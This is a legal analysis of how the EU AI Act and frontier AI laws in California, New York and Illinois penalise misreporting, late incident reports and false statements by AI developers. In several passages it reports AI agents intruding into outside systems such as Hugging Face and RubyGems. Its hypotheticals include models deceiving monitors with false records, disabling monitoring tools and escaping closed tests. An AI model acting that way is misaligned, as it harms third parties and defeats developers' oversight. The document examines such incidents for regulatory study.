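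The Commission can reopen a closed case against a company if its decision relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, and it does not have to prove that the company intended to mislead.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine for a false statement, and a formal step such as a request for information restarts the period. If a developer gives a false answer on October 1, 2026, and the Commission sends a further request on September 1, 2030, the deadline moves to September 2035. The outer limit is ten years, or October 2036 in this example, not counting any time the case spends in court. For continuing conduct, the period begins only when the conduct stops, so a company probably could not avoid a fine by withholding a required report for five years.

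The company can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. In most cases against the Commission, the court only decides whether the decision was lawful. Here it can also change the amount, so a company that appeals against a modest fine risks a larger one.

### Restricting or withdrawing a model

Article 93 allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. This could cost a company far more than the maximum fine if Europe supplies a large part of its revenue. On September 11, 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier was asked about the recent incidents and said that "in extreme cases" the Commission could do all of these things. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not publicly mentioned a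 recall in connection with specific incidents before.

A late report alone would hardly justify a recall, because a recall must be necessary and appropriate. False test results for a model that can design pathogens might justify one, since the regulator could no longer tell whether the model was safe to sell. The risk would then be the reason for the recall, and the misreporting would be part of the evidence for that risk.

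Article 93 is a weak way to obtain a missing report because its power to demand compliance covers Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation, copyright and EU representatives, but not Articles 52 or 55. The Commission can more simply request the same facts under Article 91, and failure to respond is a separate ground for a fine.

The procedural regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage. That power does not appear in Articles 91 to 93 or Article 101, so a developer could argue that the Commission gave itself a new power when the Act had authorised it only to write procedural rules.

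### Enforcement since August 2026

By early December 2026, the Commission had neither fined a provider of a general-purpose AI model nor announced formal proceedings against one. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. The Commission did not name the recipients, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the Commission had left out some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them.

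The letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may ignore a "simple" request, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. The AI Act does not distinguish simple requests from other requests. Article 91 requires the provider to supply the information, and Article 101 covers failure to comply with "a request", so a developer that ignored the letter because of its title would take a considerable risk.

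The first dispute about a missing report concerns OpenAI. The company told the AI Office about the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report of it but may not require reports of future incidents. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* found that a Commission spokesperson confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident. Independent researchers had discovered that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May, and said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploitation. It had also not reported an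 incident in which its agents turned a German-language website into a message board.

These facts do not yet establish a breach. If OpenAI's account of RubyGems is right, there was no serious harm to report. Even if the researchers are right, an attempted intrusion may not meet the Act's definition. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty narrowly, and the vague definition makes it harder to call that interpretation negligent. The Commission also could not impose fines in May, so it would have to argue that the duty to report continued after August 2 and that OpenAI was still breaching it.

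The Commission has since asked for more information about the incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Claude model had attacked three outside organisations during testing, first handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. The formal requests also removed the doubt about voluntary statements, since a false reply would now clearly fall under the information ground. The questions cover how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU and how the companies changed their safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter also summarises an open letter in which civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers warned that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations,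 and urged the EU to develop the capacity to check claims about compute and test results.

Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Both companies could argue that the Act does not cover the incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) describes uncertainty about how the Act treats a model that escapes a supposedly closed test and affects real systems. The companies can say they never intended a real-world test. The Commission can answer that the affected systems were real, and that a provider of models with systemic risk must also assess those risks during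 development. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission may treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The exemption would be a weaker defence against a fine for a misleading reply. To decide whether the exemption applies, the Commission needs to know which model was involved, whether that model was already on sale and what it did outside the test. It can probably ask about those facts lawfully under Article 91, even if the answers show the incident was exempt. A company that reported three intrusions when it knew of five could then be fined for the false number, even if the intrusions did not break the Act.

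## What does California penalise, and what escapes?

California's two-sentence penalty clause, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, makes a large frontier developer liable for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation and allows only the attorney general to sue for it.

### Four punishable failures

A large frontier developer owes a penalty if it does any of the following:

- fails to publish or transmit a "compliant document" that SB 53 requires;
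- makes a statement that breaks the ban on false and misleading statements;
- fails to report a critical safety incident as SB 53 requires;
- fails to comply with its own safety framework.

The law requires a "compliant" document, so a company can't escape the penalty just by publishing something. The transparency report on a new model must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A report that leaves out the results is not compliant, and the state does not have to prove that the omission was deliberate.

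The duty to send summaries of internal-use assessments is easier to avoid. It covers "any assessment", so a company that did none that quarter has nothing to summarise, although it may have broken a promise in its framework to do one. The company can also change its schedule. If a summary is due on March 31 and the company writes to the Office of Emergency Services on March 30 to switch from reporting every three months to every six, the state would have to show that the six-month schedule is unreasonable before it could call the summary late.

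Whether a company can be penalised for breaking its framework depends on what it promised. If the framework promises that outside experts will test every model before employees use it widely, skipping the test is a violation even if nothing goes wrong. A promise to "seek outside input where appropriate" is much harder to break. SB 53 lists ten topics that a framework must address but sets no minimum standard for most of them. A company can also weaken a promise, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

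The size of the penalty depends on "the severity of the violation". The clause does not define severity, and it does not mention intent or the company's wealth, so a court would have to decide how much they matter. The clause provides only for monetary penalties, so the attorney general would need another law to get an order forcing a company to file a missing report.

SB 53 sets no deadline for a lawsuit. California's general deadline for suing over penalties owed to the state is one year, under section 340 of the Code of Civil Procedure. A developer that sent a false summary on April 1, 2026 could argue that the state has to sue by April 1, 2027. The state might reply that the year starts only when it discovers the falsehood. The European Commission has at least five years.

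### False and misleading statements

Section 22757.12(e) of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) forbids all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also forbids large developers from making such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban extends beyond official filings, so a blog post or a chief executive's interview can break it.

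The subject of the statement matters more than where the company makes it. "Catastrophic risk" covers only harm above the 50-person or $1 billion threshold, and only if the model causes it in one of three ways: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes, among other things, risks from information already public in much the same form.

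Some important lies therefore fall outside the ban. Suppose a company says it trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations when it actually used 3 × 10^26. The lie hides the fact that SB 53 applies to the model, but it is about the amount of training computation, not the model's risk. The attorney general would probably have to sue over the documents the company failed to publish instead.

It is also unclear whether the ban covers every false incident report. Suppose a company loses control of a model in a factory, three workers are injured, and the company reports one injury. Three injuries are far from a catastrophe, so the company could argue that its statement was not about catastrophic risk. The attorney general could plausibly reply that how a company handles a loss of control is part of how it manages catastrophic risk, and that a false report is not the report the law requires. The second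 reply is less certain, because the law requires the reporting form to include "a short and plain statement" of the incident but does not expressly require an accurate one.

The ban exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. The company would probably have to prove both, because the California Supreme Court held in *Simpson Strong-Tie v. Gore* (2010) that the party relying on a statutory exemption normally has the burden of proof.

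The good-faith exception can protect a false statement when a company first makes it, but not if the company repeats it after learning it is false. A company might write in January, after a careful search of its logs, that none of its models has ever disabled a monitoring tool. In March, an engineer finds a case that the search missed. If the company repeats the statement in April, it can no longer claim good faith. If it only leaves the January page online, its liability is less clear, because the law forbids a company to "make" a false statement and does not expressly require it to correct an old one.

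Similarly, a developer that learns more after its first incident report "may" file an amended one. If it honestly reports one injury on day 10 and learns of 20 more on day 40, nothing in the reporting section clearly requires it to tell the state about them.

### When silence is a violation

A company that says nothing about an accident breaks the law only if the accident is a "critical safety incident". SB 53 has four categories:

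1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, if someone dies or is injured as a result;
2. harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
3. a death or injury caused by the loss of control of a frontier model;
4. a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

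*SB 53* (2025), a July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, contains a much wider definition. The table compares the draft bill, including the committee's amendments, with the final law.

| Event | Reportable under the July 2025 draft? | Reportable now? |
|---|---|---|
| Spies copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt | Yes | No |
| A company loses control of a model, which does $40 million of damage to another firm's servers | Yes | Probably not, unless the model also deceived its developer |
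| A model in everyday internal use hides its actions from monitoring software | Yes | Only if this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
| A model deceives its developer in a test designed to provoke deception | No | No |
| A model reaches the company's own danger threshold for the first time | Yes | No |
| A company loses control of a model, which injures one person | Yes | Yes |

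The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025) and dated September, explains that the later amendments limited some categories to incidents that result in harm. The state may therefore not learn about a near miss. For example, the theft of a model's weights may hurt nobody for months, and by the time someone uses the model in an attack, it is too late for the state to prepare.

The $40 million case depends on the meaning of "materialization". The attorney general could argue that a catastrophic risk materialised when the model escaped, and that this caused the damage. The company would answer that a risk of more than $1 billion in damage has not materialised until the damage exceeds $1 billion. The company's reading fits the definition better, but SB 53 instructs courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, which gives the attorney general's reading some support.

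A company could also point to the law's whistleblower chapter, which defines a critical safety incident separately. That definition covers unauthorised access to model weights that causes property damage, even if nobody is hurt. The legislature evidently could have included property damage in the reporting duty but did not.

Suppose a company tests a model's hacking skills, and the model deceives its monitors by sending them false records of what it is doing. The exclusion for tests probably does not apply, because the test was designed to elicit hacking, not deception. But the company still has to decide whether the deception demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", and it has an interest in deciding that it does not. A company that wrongly decides not to report can't rely on the good-faith exception, though a court would probably treat an honest mistake about such a vague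 standard as less severe.

### Developers that must report but face no penalty

Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, publish a basic transparency report and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause, section 22757.15, applies only to large frontier developers. If a start-up with $300 million in yearly revenue trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, lost control of it and hid the resulting injuries, it would break the law but owe no penalty under that section.

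A fast-growing company can remain exempt from the penalty for some time because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. If a developer earns $400 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027, it does not become a large frontier developer until January 1, 2028. Affiliates' revenue also counts, so a rich parent company cannot avoid the penalty by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary.

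Amendments in September 2025 created this gap by giving smaller frontier developers some duties but no penalty for breaching them. In the July draft, only large developers had duties, and the penalty applied to all of them. The amendments also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told the committee that he did not want to place the same obligations on start-ups as on Google, Meta or OpenAI, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), a transcript of the hearing. Three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, objected that small companies can build dangerous models too, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. That argument is hard to answer for incident reports, because an injury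 is just as serious when a small company's model causes it.

The attorney general may have another way to reach small developers. California's Unfair Competition Law covers any unlawful business practice and allows injunctions and civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The California Attorney General's Office invoked this law in its November 2026 suit against OpenAI, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. SB 53 preserves remedies under existing law, and the California Supreme Court held in *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013) that plaintiffs can use the Unfair Competition Law to enforce a statute that gives them no right to sue. A start-up would argue that the legislature deliberately confined penalties to large companies. Even if the attorney general won, a $2,500 penalty for one hidden incident would mean little to a company with $300 million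 in revenue, so an injunction ordering it to report would be more useful.

### How many violations?

SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation but does not define a violation, so the total a company can owe depends on how a court counts violations.

A large developer that discovers a reportable injury on March 1 must report it by March 16. If it reports on April 15, 30 days late, it has committed at least one violation, because the law penalises failure to report an incident "as required", which includes meeting the deadline. The attorney general does not have to show that the delay was deliberate or caused harm.

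The attorney general might argue that each day of delay is a separate violation, which would make the maximum penalty $30 million. This would probably fail. When California's legislators or voters want a penalty to grow daily, they normally write that into the law. Proposition 65, the state's law on toxic chemicals, sets its penalty "per day for each violation". SB 53 has no such wording. The length of the delay would instead affect how severe the court considers the single violation.

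A second violation is more plausible if the company has promised in its framework to report incidents on time, because a late report then breaks both the law and the framework. A court would have to decide whether to punish one delay twice. The number of violations is also unclear if an incident poses an imminent risk of death. The company must then alert a suitable authority within 24 hours, and the committee assumed in its September analysis that it must also report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. A company that does neither misses both deadlines, but the penalty clause refers to failing to report "an incident", which suggests a single violation.

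Violations are easier to count for recurring documents. If a company on the ordinary three-month schedule sends no internal-use summaries for a year, and had assessments to summarise each time, it has failed to transmit four documents and faces up to $4 million in penalties.

Repeated false statements are harder to count. Suppose a company writes "no model of ours has ever evaded our monitoring" in its framework, a transparency report, a quarterly summary and a blog post, knowing each time that this is false. A court could count one violation or four. Four seems the better reading, because the law punishes a company that "makes a statement", and this company made one four times. The attorney general might also argue that the framework, report and summary were not "compliant documents", which would bring the total to seven, but a court may well refuse to penalise the same sentence twice in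 the same document.

Other California laws allow much higher counts of violations. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), the California Supreme Court counted violations of the false-advertising law by the number of people who received the false statements, rather than by the number of separate falsehoods. Such counting can produce large penalties, as in *California v. Johnson & Johnson*, a case about misleading instructions and marketing for pelvic mesh implants. The trial court found 153,351 violations of the Unfair Competition Law and 121,844 of the False Advertising Law, and imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each, or nearly $344 million in total. In 2022, the California Court of Appeal reduced the total to about $302 million.

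Under SB 53, the same method would give an absurd maximum penalty of $100 billion if 100,000 people read the false sentence. Courts can accept huge numbers of violations under the older laws because the penalty for each is at most $2,500. SB 53's cap is 400 times higher, so a court would probably count documents instead, and the constitutional ban on excessive fines would give it another reason to do so.

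| Conduct | What the court counts | Violations | Maximum penalty | Likely to succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report 30 days late | The late report | 1 | $1 million | Yes |
| | The late report and a broken framework promise | 2 | $2 million | Uncertain |
| | Each day of delay | 30 | $30 million | Probably not |
| One false sentence in four documents | The false claim | 1 | $1 million | Possible |
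| | Each document | 4 | $4 million | Probably |
| | Each of 100,000 readers | 100,000 | $100 billion | Almost certainly not |

### How the penalty shrank

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), capped the penalty at 10% of the market price of the computing power used to train the model, and at 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $400 million of computing power, the caps would have been $40 million and $120 million. The attorney general could also have sought injunctions, damages and legal fees.

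These sums would have applied only if a violation caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* confirms that courts could not have fined a developer for most other violations. A company that sent its incident report a month late, or lied in its yearly statement of compliance, would usually have owed no penalty if nobody was in danger. An early draft would have expanded the crime of perjury, but the California Legislature later removed the criminal penalty for intentional lies.

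Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he criticised the bill for regulating models by their cost and size rather than by how people use them, and warned of "a false sense of security". He wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable", and did not complain that the penalties were too high.

When SB 53 reached the Assembly's privacy committee in July 2025, it included a civil penalty but didn't set the amount. The committee added a scale based on knowledge and danger, reasoning that the penalty should grow with the company's fault and the potential harm, and that a company should have a chance to fix a harmless first mistake. The September amendments replaced the scale with a single maximum of $1 million.

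| Violation by a large developer | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknowing and harmless, such as a late report | Usually none | $10,000; nothing for a first violation corrected within 30 days of notice | $1 million |
| Knowing, but with no serious danger | Usually none | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, with a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat | $1 million, then $10 million | $1 million |

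On paper, SB 53 is weaker than its predecessors against a reckless repeat offender but stricter on ordinary misreporting. The committee's September analysis describes the change in the maximum penalty as a cut from $10 million to $1 million, and calls the result "much more lenient" than SB 1047. This is true of the worst cases, but the $10 million maximum applied only to a company that knowingly created a serious danger more than once. For a harmless lie, the maximum rose tenfold between July and September, and for an innocent late report it rose a hundredfold.

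The committee attributed the September amendments as a whole to the concerns of the bill's opponents. Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, testified that the amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and others. Wiener called the bill "very light touch" and presented it as a way to hold companies to safety promises they had already made. He gave no specific reason at the hearing for choosing $1 million.

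Anthropic supported the final bill. It argued that without a legal duty, competition could push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes, and that the bill would hold all the large laboratories to the same standard. This supports having a penalty, but it does not show that $1 million is enough.

The three business groups objected to "a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. They also argued that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days. That argument is weak, since the law requires only a short statement and allows the company to amend it. The objection about paperwork errors is stronger. A court should set a small penalty for a trivial mistake, because the amount depends on severity. But the legislature removed the July draft's right to correct a first mistake, so a large developer that files a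 harmless report one day late has to rely on the attorney general not to sue.

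## What do New York and Illinois add?

New York and Illinois punish the same four failures as California, with the same maximum of $1 million for a first violation, but their maximum rises to $3 million for later violations. Both states can also charge a large developer $1,000 a day for not filing a statement about its owners. Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

As in California, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalty, only a large frontier developer can owe it, and the amount depends on the severity of the violation. The Illinois General Assembly added a fifth failure, going without the yearly independent audit required starting in 2028.

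Some duties are also easier to break than California's. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), New York's safety frameworks must explain in detail how a company will "handle" risks. In California and Illinois, the frameworks only have to describe how the company "approaches" them. A detailed plan contains more promises that a company can be caught breaking. Illinois also requires the risk summaries in a transparency report to be machine-readable, so an accurate report in the wrong format may not comply.

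The 72-hour deadline for incident reports is stricter than New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, first described it. Her signing memo, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), started the 72 hours when the developer determined that an incident had occurred. The enacted text, on Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422*, also starts them when the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that one has occurred. If engineers have clear evidence at noon on Monday that a model has injured someone, but the company's lawyers do not classify it as an incident until noon on Friday, the report is due on Thursday under the enacted text. It would have been due the following Monday under the memo's wording.

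### What makes a violation "subsequent"?

New York's penalty clause, on the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) page, allows a penalty of up to $1 million "for a first violation" and up to $3 million "per subsequent violation". The Illinois clause is nearly identical. Neither clause defines "subsequent", mentions an earlier judgment or requires the two violations to be of the same kind.

The simplest reading is that any earlier breach is enough. If a company commits n violations one after another, then

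maximum penalty = $1 million + (n − 1) × $3 million

A company that fails to send four quarterly summaries could therefore owe $10 million in New York, even if the attorney general sues over all four at once. The maximum would be $4 million in California, and also in New York if a violation counted as "subsequent" only after a court had ruled on an earlier one.

Companies will probably argue that a court must rule on an earlier violation before the higher penalty for repeat offenders can apply. Courts tend to interpret penalties narrowly. Higher penalties for repeat offenders are also usually meant for those who ignored a warning, and a company that made the same mistake four times because it misunderstood the law has had no warning.

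The wording favours the attorneys general, however. New York's legislature can explicitly require an earlier judgment, as it did in the state's Penal Law, which treats someone as a second felony offender only if a court sentenced them for the first felony before they committed the next. In *Deal v. United States* (1993), the US Supreme Court even held that a "second or subsequent conviction" under a federal gun law could come from the same trial as the first. An earlier breach is therefore probably enough, though no court has ruled on either act. A judge who finds this harsh can still set a low penalty, because $3 million is the maximum.

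Neither act sets a deadline for a lawsuit. New York's general limit for penalties created by statute is three years. In Illinois it is two, though the state's courts have exempted some government suits brought in the public interest. Both attorneys general therefore have more time than California's, who may have only one year.

### A penalty that grows each day

The enacted texts confirm the reported daily penalty. The New York provision, published on the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) page, allows the new AI office to charge a company $1,000 for each day that it fails to file its disclosure statement or correct false information in it. The office must first give notice and hold a hearing, but does not need to go to court. The Illinois agency has the same power.

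A daily penalty gives a late company a reason to file quickly, because each day of delay adds to what it owes. Under a flat cap, a company that is one day late already faces the $1 million maximum, and another month of delay does not raise it. The company may prefer to stay silent, since a late report reveals that it missed the deadline.

This daily penalty is weak because it is small. A company that files 30 days late owes $30,000, and it would owe $1 million only after 1,000 days, or almost three years. A company can face both kinds of penalty, because both acts allow the daily charge "in addition to any other penalty". An attorney general could argue that the disclosure statement is also one of the documents a company must transmit, and seek up to $1 million more.

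Frequent changes of ownership make late filings likely. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it and renew the statement whenever the information materially changes. If an investor's stake rises from 4% to 6% and the company takes 40 days to renew the statement, it could owe $40,000 in each state.

The provision on false information has no exception for honest mistakes. It is unclear whether the daily charge starts when the company files the false information or only when it learns of the error. The words "fails to correct" suggest the company must at least have had a chance to fix it.

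The daily penalty covers lists of owners and contact persons but not incident reports. A company that hides an injury for a year faces only a penalty with a flat cap, although that delay matters far more than a late list.

### New York's new office

New York's AI office will be part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The department already has some relevant experience, because its cybersecurity rules require financial firms to report certain incidents within 72 hours. Large frontier developers will each pay a proportionate share of the office's costs. If a developer does not pay on time, the office can levy an amount equal to the share owed, but the daily penalty does not apply to late payment.

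The office can also write rules. According to the New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026) page, the office may "consider" further reporting requirements, including information after an incident and the delivery of safety frameworks to it. Such rules could close a gap in both New York's and California's acts, neither of which clearly obliges a developer to update an incident report when it learns more. For example, the office could require a second report after 30 days.

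A company that ignored such a rule would probably face the $1 million or $3 million maximum, because the penalty clause covers any document the act requires. The same section authorises the office to adopt rules to implement the act, which would weaken an objection that a power to "consider" requirements is not a power to impose them. The Illinois Act grants no comparable general power to make rules.

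The office cannot itself sue for the main penalty. It receives the incident reports and must consider passing them to the attorney general, who decides whether to sue. In Illinois, developers must send incident reports directly to the attorney general as well as to the agency.

### How New York's penalties shrank

The New York legislature passed a much harsher bill in June 2025. Counsel Stack's *Violations* (2026) preserves the original penalty clause, which also let the attorney general seek an injunction. The enacted clause does not mention injunctions, but the attorney general may still be able to get one under Executive Law section 63(12), a general law against repeated illegal acts in business.

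| Version of the RAISE Act | Maximum for a first violation | Maximum for a later violation | Incident deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature's bill, June 2025 | $10 million | $30 million | 72 hours |
| Governor's proposal, December 2025 | $1 million | $1 million | 15 days |
| Final law, as amended in 2026 | $1 million | $3 million | 72 hours |

Hochul proposed replacing the whole bill with text close to California's. Dayen, who reported the proposal in *The American Prospect*, wrote that industry groups had demanded similar changes and that the trade association Tech:NYC and the investor Ron Conway had recently held fundraisers for her. Supporters of the bill had also held a fundraiser for her.

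The governor's main public argument for the law was consistency. *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* (Andrews) quotes her as saying that it created a "unified benchmark" with California while the federal government lagged behind. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the final law and said that similar laws in two large states were good for policy overall. Finger Lakes Public Radio (2025) reported that Leading the Future, an industry-backed political committee, had attacked the original bill in an advertisement for adding to a "chaotic patchwork of state rules".

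These arguments support common definitions and deadlines, but not a smaller penalty. A company can follow the same reporting procedure in two states whether the maximum penalty is $1 million or $30 million, because the size of the penalty matters only if the company breaks the rules.

The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, wanted California's law to be a minimum. Their press release, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), says that the act "increases fines" to $3 million for repeat violations. That is more than California's law allows, but 90% less than their own bill proposed. The act also leaves out their test based on computing costs instead of revenue, which would have covered developers that spend heavily but earn little, including some Chinese companies.

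New York adds a second attorney general who can sue over misreporting when California chooses not to. When the governor proposed copying California's law, Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* called the proposal largely redundant, because its main effect would be to let another attorney general punish violators.

Illinois adopted New York's final amounts in 2026. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, Illinois Attorney General Kwame Raoul said at the signing ceremony that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough" but called the law a beginning.

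### One hidden incident in three states

Suppose a large developer loses control of a model at noon on February 1, 2028, and the model injures a worker. The company knows the facts immediately but tells nobody. It misses the New York and Illinois deadlines on February 4 and California's on February 16. In September, it hides a second incident of the same kind.

| Failure to report | California | New York | Illinois | Total maximum |
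|---|---|---|---|---|
| First incident | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | $3 million |
| Second incident, if an earlier breach is enough | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million | $7 million |
| Second incident, if a court must rule first and none has | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | $3 million |

Once courts in New York and Illinois have penalised the first failure, a later one can cost $7 million on either reading.

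The total could be higher if courts also penalised the company for breaking a promise in its framework to report incidents on time. The first incident could then cost between $6 million and $10 million, depending on whether the second of two simultaneous violations counts as "subsequent". The second incident could cost up to $14 million.

Paying a penalty to one state would not settle the other states' claims. The Illinois Act makes its duties additional to those under other laws, and it requires reports of "any" critical safety incident involving a developer's frontier models, wherever it happens. A company might object that Illinois has no authority over an accident in a Nevada warehouse, which raises a constitutional question.

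### Federal attempts to override state laws

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, expected the task force to argue that state laws burden trade between states or conflict with existing federal regulations. The order also told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and restrict broadband funding for states that keep them, according to S&P Global. Two Republican congressmen asked the Commerce Department in February 2026 to put the RAISE Act on the list. The list was due on March 11, but the department had not published it more than a month later (Axios' *AI+ Government*).

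The executive order does not itself cancel any penalty. ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) notes that state AI laws remain enforceable unless a court or Congress intervenes. By early December 2026, Congress had not overridden the California, New York or Illinois frontier laws, and nobody appears to have sued to block their penalties.

The administration's first known court challenge to a state AI law came in April 2026, when the Justice Department joined a suit by the AI developer xAI against Colorado's AI Act (Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026)). That act is a different kind of law, which aims to prevent discrimination by AI systems. Colorado's attorney general then agreed not to enforce the act against xAI until the court decides whether to suspend it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging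 Colorado AI Act*. A similar agreement in New York could delay penalties without any ruling that the law is invalid.

The trade argument looks weak against the three frontier laws, because they treat local and out-of-state developers alike. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court refused to strike down a California pork law just for affecting farmers in other states. The argument that the laws conflict with federal law is weaker still, because no federal law requires frontier developers to report.

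Free speech may be a better argument. Davis Wright Tremaine expected the government to argue that the RAISE Act forces developers to adopt the state's views on safety. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court sided with a social media company that objected to reporting its policies on hate speech and disinformation. A developer could similarly object to publishing its views on catastrophic risk. That objection is less persuasive against a requirement to report confidentially that a model injured someone on a certain date.

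Congress could remove the penalties more reliably than a court. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would require large developers to disclose catastrophic risks, but would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. States could argue that a duty to report accidents involving finished models does not target development. If that argument failed, the ban on enforcement could also stop suits over reports that companies falsified before the bill passed.

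*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a Senate draft would override state AI laws too, and would let the federal government block unsafe models. Congress has passed neither proposal.

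## How did California's law fare in its first disputes?

By early December 2026, California had not imposed a penalty under SB 53 or publicly asked a court for one. A watchdog had accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times, and the state had concluded that the year's best-known AI accident fell outside the reporting duty. The attorney general sued OpenAI in November, but under older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances.

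### The missing risk tiers

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, the safety document that SB 53 requires, in May 2026. In it, the company promised to assess each new model for four dangers: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It would assign the model a risk tier from one to three for each danger, and each tier would require particular safeguards.

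The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleges that OpenAI did not keep this promise. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the company released GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing any tiers. The models' system cards, the safety reports OpenAI publishes with its releases, had no sections on the four dangers.

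OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance with SB 53. It had evaluated GPT-5.6 and Astra under a different document, its Preparedness Framework, and had given Astra that framework's highest rating for cyber risk, "critical". The company called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and said the Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices fit specific regulatory requirements.

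This answer is fair for cyberattacks, since a "critical" rating is at least as clear a warning to the public as a tier number. It is much weaker for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of that risk, so OpenAI can't point to an equivalent result.

OpenAI may have assigned the tiers internally without publishing them. That could satisfy a promise to assess the models, but omitting the result for loss of control would make its transparency report incomplete. If OpenAI never made that assessment, it broke its framework. Either would violate SB 53.

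OpenAI has a better defence on manipulation, which does not appear in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The four dangers match those in the EU's Code of Practice, so the company could argue it made this promise for European regulators. A court would then have to decide whether California can penalise a company for breaking any promise in its framework or only those about catastrophic risk.

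At one violation per model, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. If a court counted each missing tier as a violation, there would be 12 violations and the maximum would be $12 million. OpenAI might reduce the number of violations by arguing that GPT-5.6 and its preview were the same model.

OpenAI's reply could in theory be a violation too, if it was a false statement about following the framework. But the word "confident" makes it a statement of opinion on a disputed legal question, and the good-faith exemption would probably protect the reply.

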